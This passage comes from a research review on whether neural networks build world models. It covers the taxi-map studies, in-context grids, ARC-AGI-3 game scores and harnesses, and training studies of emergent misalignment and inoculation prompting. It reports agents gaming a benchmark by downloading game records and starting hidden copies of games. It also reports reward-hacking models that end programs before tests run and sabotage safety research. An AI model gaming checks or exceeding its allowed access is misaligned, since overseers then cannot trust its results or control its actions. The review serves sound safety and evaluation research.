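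Vafa and colleagues tried their new measures on networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride had a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The networks' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and their activity seemed to encode the taxi's location, but the networks did badly on these measures. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the networks' routes implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. The networks also often failed when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. Networks trained on Othello and on logic puzzles showed similar incoherence. In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues reported a related result for networks trained on the paths of planets. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, these networks failed to recover Newton's laws.

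Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the taxi network trained on random walks through the streets. They found an accurate map inside it, with a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. When they used these patterns to change the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network's next turn led to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

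They also tested the streets. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. The network also has a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. Without this pattern, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

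A network with a good map can still make illegal turns because it has only 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so their patterns overlap. Usually the pattern for the true position is strong enough to stand out. On long rides that are still far from their destination, it weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal there but isn't at the taxi's actual position. Such states made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the competing patterns, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

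Their explanation also covers the test with two routes to the same place. Of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, 94 failed the test, yet in every pair a probe read the correct shared intersection from both routes. The failures arose later, on the difficult continuation. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

The map of Manhattan is a stored world model, and the taxi's position on a particular ride is part of a situation model. So the stored model was largely sound, and the network failed because it lost track of the present situation when it was unlike its training. Like a bad map, this failure leads to illegal turns, and with repeated detours the network still made one on about a quarter of rides. But to fix it, the network needs a stronger signal for where it is rather than a better map. The analysis covers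 only one network, and it doesn't show that the orbit networks contain Newton's laws somewhere.

### An invented map in the context window

The taxi network was trained on Manhattan. A map that first appears in a language model's context window is a closer match to an unfamiliar setting. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a four-by-four grid. They listed the words in the order they reached them by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours, then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid.

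After enough words, the model gave most of its probability to legal next steps. Its activity had also changed. To measure this, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activity for neighbouring words:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is low when neighbouring words have similar activity. E fell as the list grew, and a two-dimensional plot of the activity looked like the grid. E reached its lowest point shortly before the predictions improved sharply, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

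In one experiment, researchers arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. The usual order, which the model had already stored, still dominated its internal activity, while the new order appeared at the same time in weaker directions. Even so, with enough context the model's predictions followed the new order.

Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Many language models contain induction circuits, groups of attention heads that follow the rule "if B came after A earlier, predict B when A appears again". Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours, so a model can use this rule to predict legal steps without any map. When Arditi switched off the 32 heads that most clearly follow the rule, accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%. Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, left it at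 about 85%.

The grid in the activity may be a side effect. The circuits rely on heads that mix each word's activity with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Arditi imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random list of numbers, then adding to it the average of its neighbours' lists. That step alone produced a grid in the plot, because words with neighbours in common shared some of the same numbers. The imitation doesn't explain why the grid in the real model takes so long to appear.

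In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome erased the part of the model's activity that contains the grid to test whether the model uses it. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while erasing an equally large random part had no effect. The model therefore seems to make some use of the grid but can do much of the task without it.

Predicting the next step is a poor test, since the answer is usually in the list already. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) set a task whose answer can't be looked up in the list. After the random walk, they gave the model examples that each paired a word with the word two steps further down the grid, and asked it to complete a new pair. Anyone who had worked out the grid could do this easily.

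Lepori and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B and three versions of Gemma 3, which mostly failed at the task. Their best accuracy was about 40%, on the smallest grid. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates, accuracy rose sharply, to more than 75% for some models, so the models could often infer the rule from the examples. The grid was also present in the models' activity for the random walk, but it was less clear in their activity for the same words in the examples. Lepori and colleagues call this kind of representation inert, meaning that a probe can read it but it does not affect the answer. Judged by whether they could answer unforeseen questions, these models had at best part of a situation model.

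Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, made the same kind of representation more useful by showing models up to 32 solved problems of the same type before the real one. Each example had the words (this time names of fruit) in different places. All nine models they tried did better, and the improvement levelled off as the number of examples grew.

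They examined three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to find out why. Probes could read the grid equally well whether or not the models had seen solved problems, so the solved problems did not help the models construct it. The researchers then erased the grid from the models' activity and compared the damage with the damage from erasing random directions. The grid mattered more when the model had seen solved problems. Its representation had also moved to a different part of the activity, where later layers may be better able to use it.

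This is the clearest evidence so far that constructing a representation and using it are separate steps. But using the grid may not explain the whole improvement. Matsutani and colleagues note that the models may also have learned shortcuts, such as ruling out fruits that had already appeared as answers. Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding solved problems and found little benefit, but they used at most three and left the words in the same places each time. Somebody facing an unfamiliar situation seldom has solved examples from similar ones, so it is encouraging that the examples helped even when they came from grids of a different shape.

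### Is it all a bag of heuristics?

Some researchers suspect that what looks like a world model in a network is only a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each work in some cases. An Othello network might pick out legal moves by combining thousands of rules about small groups of squares, even though none of the rules represents the board. This would explain why networks can be nearly perfect on familiar cases but fail on slight variations that their rules don't cover.

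Several findings fit this view. The remove tag is a rule that works as long as no two boxes hold the same thing. An induction circuit is a rule for repeating pairs of words, and it is enough to do most of Park and colleagues' task. In both cases researchers used the rule to predict new behaviour, which supports the view better than observing that a model makes strange mistakes.

Behaviour alone can't establish whether a network has a model or only heuristics, and the taxi network is the best example of how failures can mislead. Its outputs looked like the work of inconsistent rules, and Vafa and colleagues took them as evidence of an incoherent map. But Beckmann and colleagues found one largely accurate map, and a mechanism that accounts for most of the errors.

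Much of the disagreement is about whether the rules share a common representation. The taxi network has separate mechanisms for choosing legal turns and for heading towards the destination. Both depend on the network's representation of the taxi's position, though each could be called a heuristic. When the researchers changed the represented position, the network picked the turn that led to the destination from the new one. Rules that each responded to a different feature of the ride would not normally adjust together like this. CodeLlama, by contrast, seems to have no representation of Box 3 for the rules to share, so a removal from Box 0 can change its answer about Box 3.

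Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers should study separate abilities, such as representing the streets, tracking a position and heading for a goal, instead of asking whether a network has a world model. In their network, these abilities developed at different stages of training. The network learned which turns are legal and where the destination lies before it could locate the taxi precisely.

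### Models that outsiders can't open

Almost all of this work is on small or older networks. Probes and interventions require access to internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models. The largest language model that Tang and colleagues examined has 70 billion weights and dates from 2024, and the taxi network can only give directions.

Lepori and colleagues gave their grid problems to four commercial reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could study only what the models wrote. Some models did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids, even with random walks of 1,500 words. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the researchers stated the coordinates, so the difficulty lay in working out the grid or in using it. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, which may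 do better.

A reasoning model could also keep its situation model in its chain of thought, where a probe of its activity on the original words would miss it. To test how much the written reasoning matters, Lepori and colleagues removed it from the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro became worse at both predicting the next word and completing the pairs, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without it.

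## Games whose rules the player must discover

In the tests so far, people and models received the facts they needed as a story, a picture or a list. A video game without instructions provides only a screen and some controls. The player has to act to find out which shapes are objects, what each button does and what counts as winning. Ying and colleagues proposed such games as a test of whether machines can build and revise a model of an unknown environment.

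A newly invented game is a strict test because the player can't have memorized a solution. Later levels combine the same rules in new ways, so they also test whether the player understood the earlier ones. Someone who won the first level through a lucky series of moves will probably get stuck on the second. But a player can also win without understanding the rules, by trying every move in every position until something works, so researchers count how many lives or moves a player needs.

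### People and machines in 2025

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) tested people and machines on ten simple games. The player moved a coloured square among other coloured squares, some of them deadly, and had to finish four levels. Forty people each played five of the games, learning from experience alone. In nine of the ten games, the median player solved the game within ten lives.

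The researchers' own program solved all ten. It learns a game by writing rulebooks, which are short programs that specify what kind of thing each colour is, what happens when two things touch, and how the player wins or loses. A game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible rulebooks, so the program keeps only 20 candidates and repeatedly improves them.

1. It replays its past moves in each candidate and checks how often the candidate produces what really happened.
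2. It makes more copies of the candidates that fit best, then tries changing one rule at a time.
3. It chooses something to do next, such as touching a yellow square. It favours actions that would help it win and actions whose outcome the candidates disagree about.
4. It plans its next ten moves by simulating them in the best candidate.

If ten candidate rule sets predict that touching yellow kills the player and ten predict that it scores a point, touching yellow once gives the player strong evidence against half of them.

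A language-model agent did far worse. It used Llama-3.1-70B, the same model as Wong and colleagues' program-writing system, with a scratch pad and chain-of-thought reasoning. It solved at most one level in each game and none in seven of them. A neural network that learned purely by trial and error solved no levels within ten lives.

The comparison favours the program, because it chose from a list of the kinds of rule that the games' designers had used, while the people and the language model had no such list. The program could not have discovered a kind of rule that wasn't on its list, however long it played.

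Individual results also varied widely around the median. In a game where players have to push objects together to create new ones, a quarter of the participants tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the program, while 40% finished fewer than two of the four levels.

Another group first read advice from someone who had already played. They needed a median of 2.25 attempts, compared with 4 for players without advice. But advice could stop people from learning. One player read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous and avoided them for the first three attempts, whereas other players touched them about five times in the same period. The language-model agent did not do significantly better with advice, so a lack of information was not its only problem.

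### ARC-AGI-3

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 new games, also called ARC-AGI-3, that the foundation released in March 2026. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the goal. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

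If a typical person completes a level in h actions and an AI system completes it in a actions, the system's score for that level is

score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking time does not affect the score. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first three and fails the fourth gets 40%.

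ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some first-time players completed each one. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored about 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The typical person in the formula is the median player among those who completed the level, a higher standard than the average tester.

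ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps another 55 semi-private, testing companies' models on them over the internet without publishing them, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones mostly work differently, so a score on one set is weak evidence of the score on another.

### From under 1% to 100%

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that controls what the model sees, what it can keep in memory and which tools it has. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model, provides no tools, and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The provider harness also lets the model use the memory features its developer built. The table shows official scores, which ARC Prize bases on the semi-private games.

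| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) recorded the jump to 30.2%. The September scores come from ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an article on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4, gives the standard scores for the two November models. The gap between harnesses was even larger for Google's Gemini 4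 Argon, which scored 49.8% on the standard one and 97.5% on the other.

To score 100%, a model has to complete every level of every game in about as few actions as the human baseline, although using fewer actions on one level can make up for using more on another in the same game. Eight months earlier, no leading model scored above 1%.

### How the early models failed

While scores were still that low, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings.

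In the game cd82, the player must use a container and some paint to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. The solution is to turn the container the right way and then dip it. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move, and the key that poured or dipped paint by its sixth. It never combined these facts into a way of copying the picture, and it scored zero. This was the most common kind of failure, in which a model correctly identified what a key did but didn't work out how that fitted into the game.

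GPT-5.5 went wrong on the game cd82 because it applied rules from other games, interpreting the scene in terms of falling sand and Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour. In other runs, the models treated the game as Tetris, Frogger or Pong and used their moves to test ideas that made sense only in those games. A stored world model helps when it fits the game, but in these runs superficial resemblances led the models to apply the wrong one.

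Models also won levels without understanding them. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported the character it was controlling. GPT-5.5 noticed that the player can switch to the second character, which may be what the click does. The first level was easy enough that Opus 4.7's mistake didn't matter, but winning made it more confident in the false rule. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but Opus 4.7 thought it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

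According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept considering others and didn't act on it. In Wong and colleagues' terms, both often retrieved the relevant facts but failed to build a good ad hoc model from them.

The evidence is what the models wrote about their own play, and ARC Prize used a special mode to get GPT-5.5's explanations. The runs also can't show how much of the models' difficulty came from the harness.

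### Remembering between moves

OpenAI studied the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The model normally reasons privately before it acts, and the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 screens, barely more than the 37 moves Opus 4.7 made on the first level of ka59.

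OpenAI changed both settings. It used retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the context window, and compaction, which replaces an overlong record with a summary so that early discoveries aren't simply cut off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It also spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch.

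A low score on the standard harness can therefore mean that a model never built a situation model, or that it built one and lost it. A person playing the same game remembers why they made their last move, so in this respect the provider harness is closer to the human test conditions.

ARC Prize responded that it leaves company-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Since September, ARC Prize has published results for both harnesses.

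GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that retained reasoning is only part of the explanation. On the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the provider harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including "none". If "none" does turn off private reasoning, the model had no reasoning to retain at that setting, so most of the gain there must come from something else, such as better access to its past moves. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published scores with only one of the two memory features switched on.

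### Rules in shorthand

On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in a compact code it made up for each game. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, Astra referred to each mechanism by the number of its colour. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan of three ordered steps. Another note paired each operation with the coordinates of the control that performs it. In a different game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced.

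These notes contain what Opus 4.7 lacked in cd82. They connect each control to its effect and each effect to a plan, and they separate the general rules from the current state. Claude Opus 5 had done this before Astra. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one for guards on patrol, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Astra extended its model as the game introduced new elements, much as Ying and colleagues propose that people do.

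Notes can look like a situation model without affecting play, just as the grids that Lepori and colleagues found inside language models had little effect on the models' answers. That is less likely here, because the notes are one of the few things a language model can carry from move to move on the standard harness. A direct test would be to swap two coordinates in a note and see whether Astra then clicks in the wrong place, but ARC Prize reports no such test. The notes probably also left out a lot that Astra needed, since it did much better with fuller memory.

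Astra's efficiency is stronger evidence that it understood the games. On the provider harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that tried moves at random until something worked would need far more. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

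### Does the model have to be code?

Colas and colleagues' program wrote its rulebooks as code, and so did Astra when it could. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of one agent on the 25 public games to test whether this helps. All four could write and run Python, save files and continue a single conversation throughout a game, but they differed in what they had to maintain.

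- The text version kept a written description of how the game works.
- The code version also kept a program that simulates the game.
- The simplified version received regular instructions to replace special cases in its program with general rules. Many sets of rules fit a few observations, and a simpler set is more likely to hold on the next level.
- The checked version also had to test its program against the past. A checking tool replayed every recorded move in the program and compared the resulting screens with the real ones, cell by cell.

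A perfect match shows only that the program fits what has already happened, while a mismatch proves that something in it is wrong.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Code | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
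| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The model and effort level usually mattered more than the version. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.4 in the first row to 72.5 in the fourth, while the best and worst versions in any row differed by at most 14.5 points. Requiring code lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort levels, perhaps because the model spent effort maintaining the program instead of playing.

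The checked version came first in every row, though sometimes by a small margin. In the first four rows, it used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Its lead may not come from the checking alone, because it also received ready-made templates and helper programs.

Each agent played each game only once, so luck also affects the scores, and a single game can change an agent's average by up to 4 points. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the checked version scored 4.8 on a game where the text version scored 90.6, apparently because it got stuck on a wrong idea. That failure lowered its average by more than its overall lead over the text version.

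In a slightly updated version of the system, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed all 183 levels with only a text description, using 10,111 actions against 17,135 for the human baseline. The checked version also completed every level, using 7,758 actions. Playing these games well therefore doesn't require a program that is accurate for every cell, though such a program may save some moves. Rodionov's text agents could still write short programs, so the result doesn't show that they could complete the levels without any code.

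The study also helps separate the model's effect on scores from the harness's. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's memory settings and 96.0% when run as Rodionov's text agent. Rodionov's agent had Python, files and instructions to keep a description of the game. It could also take up to 1,500 actions on a level, whereas ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions.

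### Noticing that something is missing

A player needs some way to detect that its model lacks an important variable. The system in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) groups its observations by type of object, action and circumstances, and counts the outcomes in each group. Because these games involve no chance, the model must be leaving something out if the same action has different outcomes in what look like the same circumstances.

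Suppose you click on a tile ten times. It changes colour five times and stays the same five times. The system measures the uncertainty in such a group with a normalised entropy, which is 1 when all outcomes seem equally likely and approaches 0 as one of them becomes certain:

η = H(q) / log m

Here q is the set of estimated probabilities of the outcomes, H(q) is their entropy and m is the number of possible outcomes. The system adds 1 to every count before estimating the probabilities, so counts of five and five give 6/12 each, and η is 1. It then looks for a property that separates the outcomes. If the tile changed only when its neighbour was blue, the system can split the ten clicks by the neighbour's colour into two groups of five identical outcomes. In each group the probabilities become 6/7 and 1/7, and η falls to about 0.59, so the neighbour's colour belongs in the model. More clicks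 with the same results would bring η closer to 0.

With this method and a simulation written in code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the public games, compared with 1.5% by itself. Much of that increase could come from memory and tools, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Courtis and colleagues got a more informative result by removing only the tracking of uncertainty, which lowered the score by about 20 points. That drop is larger than any difference between versions in Rodionov's table, so choosing what to test next may matter more than the form in which a player writes its model. However, the two studies used different language models and systems, and nobody has compared the two effects directly.

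### Practice and contamination

The highest scores for agents with elaborate harnesses come from the public games, and ARC Prize does not count these scores as progress. To show that a high public score can mean little, it published a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Selective reruns can also raise a score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues took every game on which their agent scored below 80, reran it with another model or more effort, and kept the better result.

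A harness that works on some games may fail on others. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game.

Agents can also find answers that they aren't supposed to have. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) describes an audit of runs from an early version of his system. One agent appeared to have downloaded a record of the game it was playing, and another appeared to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try out moves without using up those in the original. Rodionov then blocked internet access, removed the games' names and prevented agents from starting second copies. The results in the table come from this safer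 system.

These precautions can't remove what a model learned in training. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and might recognise one from the screen alone. The results for GPT-5.4 are less open to this doubt, because ARC Prize tested that model at the launch, when it scored 0.2% on the semi-private games. With a memory and tools, as Rodionov's agent, it completed every level of the paint game, cd82, in seven of the eight combinations of version and effort. This makes it less likely that the early failures came from an inability to model new games at all.

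Scores on the semi-private games are better evidence, because no one can look up the solutions. But a company could still train a model on a huge number of similar games, deliberately or not, and ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. Those puzzles use numbers to stand for colours, and when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think without explaining the code, the model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. A high score on hidden games therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can work out any new game, because the model may have practised on thousands of similar ones.

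Entries in the competition on the fully private games run without an internet connection, which reduces the risk of a leak. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *ARC Prize 2026: ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes the lab's earlier entry, which won a prize in June, as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Such entries show that a system can handle private games, but their makers designed them for this one kind of game.

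All of these games are also simpler than most unfamiliar settings, because they have a definite goal and the same action in the same state always has the same result. A single wrong prediction therefore proves that the player's model needs fixing. But in a canoe race, the stronger crew sometimes loses through bad luck, and a reasoner who revised the whole model after every upset would make the mistake Llama-3.1-70B made in the Model Olympics.

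## Training experiments in which the described situation changes what is learned

A language model's weights stayed fixed while it played those games, but training changes them. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same behaviour, describe the situation differently to each, and then compare the copies in situations that were not in the training data. If the copies respond differently, the behaviour they were trained on can't alone explain what they learned.

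### Insecure code for a security class

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to teach language models to write code with security holes. The users in the examples had not asked for the holes, and the assistant did not mention them. Afterwards the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, a pattern Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the wording of the questions evoked coding.

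One control used exactly the same code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as showing examples to students in a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request explains the code without any malice by the assistant. Malice is a more natural explanation when nobody has asked for security holes.

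Because the assistant's answers were identical in both versions, their length or style can't account for the difference. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and the safe advice seemed to cure the model almost immediately and permanently. But the safe answers were also much longer, and most of the rapid cure disappeared after the researchers matched the lengths.

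Dubiński and colleagues repeated the security-class experiment and added a test that wrapped ordinary questions in a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions but misaligned answers to 7.1% of the wrapped ones. Copies trained on secure code gave almost none to either. GPT-4o, one of the models in the original study, reached only 0.3% on the wrapped questions. The class framing therefore left some misalignment in GPT-4.1, which appeared when a question mentioned a class.

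### Perhaps the description is only a cue

This result suggests a rival explanation, in which the model learns to write insecure code only when a certain kind of text is present and never interprets the class as an innocent reason. Ordinary questions don't contain that text. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this conditionalization. If it were the whole explanation, any fixed phrase would protect a model as well as a sensible reason does.

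Models can learn such cues. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. No description excused the poison. The model answered ordinary questions well but gave some misaligned answers to questions involving fishing or the sea. Training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect.

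| Model and training data | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | Class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

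### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025 two groups independently described a technique called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English, but often in capitals.

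They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code. Emergent misalignment almost disappeared, although the model still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also worked on two other sets of examples, one of which contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature.

Two of their experiments help separate the explanations. The first compared two similar instructions for the insecure code. One stated that the model's code often has a subtle error, and the other only that users often ask for code. Both were fixed phrases that the researchers removed before the test, but only the first protected the model. In the second experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After this, "You are Bob" limited how much Spanish the model picked up from the capitalised Spanish answers, because of what it had learned about Bob. A matching experiment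 with Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on four other problems, including flattery and code that passes only the visible tests. Unrelated instructions again worked much worse. In four of the five cases they checked, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also protected better against learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

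Riché and Warncke found more support for cues in seven setups with smaller models. Irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, sometimes protected a model as well as a relevant instruction did. Rewording the relevant instruction thousands of times, so that no fixed phrase remained, removed much of the protection against emergent misalignment. They conclude that cues explain part of the effect and that how much they explain varies between setups, but they ran each condition only once.

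The cue explanation also predicts that the bad behaviour will return in full when the instruction is present again. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, three models with 6.9 billion weights gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time without inoculation and 0.2% to 0.3% of the time with a strong version of it. Some of the protection remained when the instruction was present during the test, and placebo instructions gave less protection.

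So the meaning of the instruction matters, but perhaps for a simple reason. Training changes a model less when the model already expects the answer. Suppose a model chooses between secure and insecure code, and gives the insecure code a probability p. The usual training loss is −log p, and the strength of the push on the model's log-odds is

push = 1 − p

If p is 1%, the push is 0.99. If an instruction raises p to 90%, the push falls to 0.10, so the example has much less effect on the weights. A teacher's request would have the same effect, which is why Tan and colleagues regard the security class as a form of inoculation. This requires the model to understand the request, but not to represent the teacher, the students or what they will do with the code.

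Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, protected models without describing any situation. They first trained an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, to produce the bad behaviour. They attached it while training the model on the mixed data, then removed it. Across nine setups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour, but the model also lost some of the wanted behaviour. Supplying the bad behaviour during training can therefore be enough to protect the model, even without giving it a reason for that behaviour.

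### Permission to cheat

The training examples discussed so far were prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes those that score well more likely. This can teach the model reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the company's coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. When the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but their broader misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. The researchers tested the models without those instructions, so some of this drop could be due to the absence of a cue the models had seen in training.

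Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to hack, but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. With the smallest model, the researchers tried six instructions ranging from "don't hack" to "please hack". They found no clear benefit from permission to hack, but misalignment was so low to begin with that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

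Jose and Stastny (2026) did reproduce the benefit in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave 103 coding problems to Llama-3.3-70B with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Models that hacked without permission became more misaligned, while those that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

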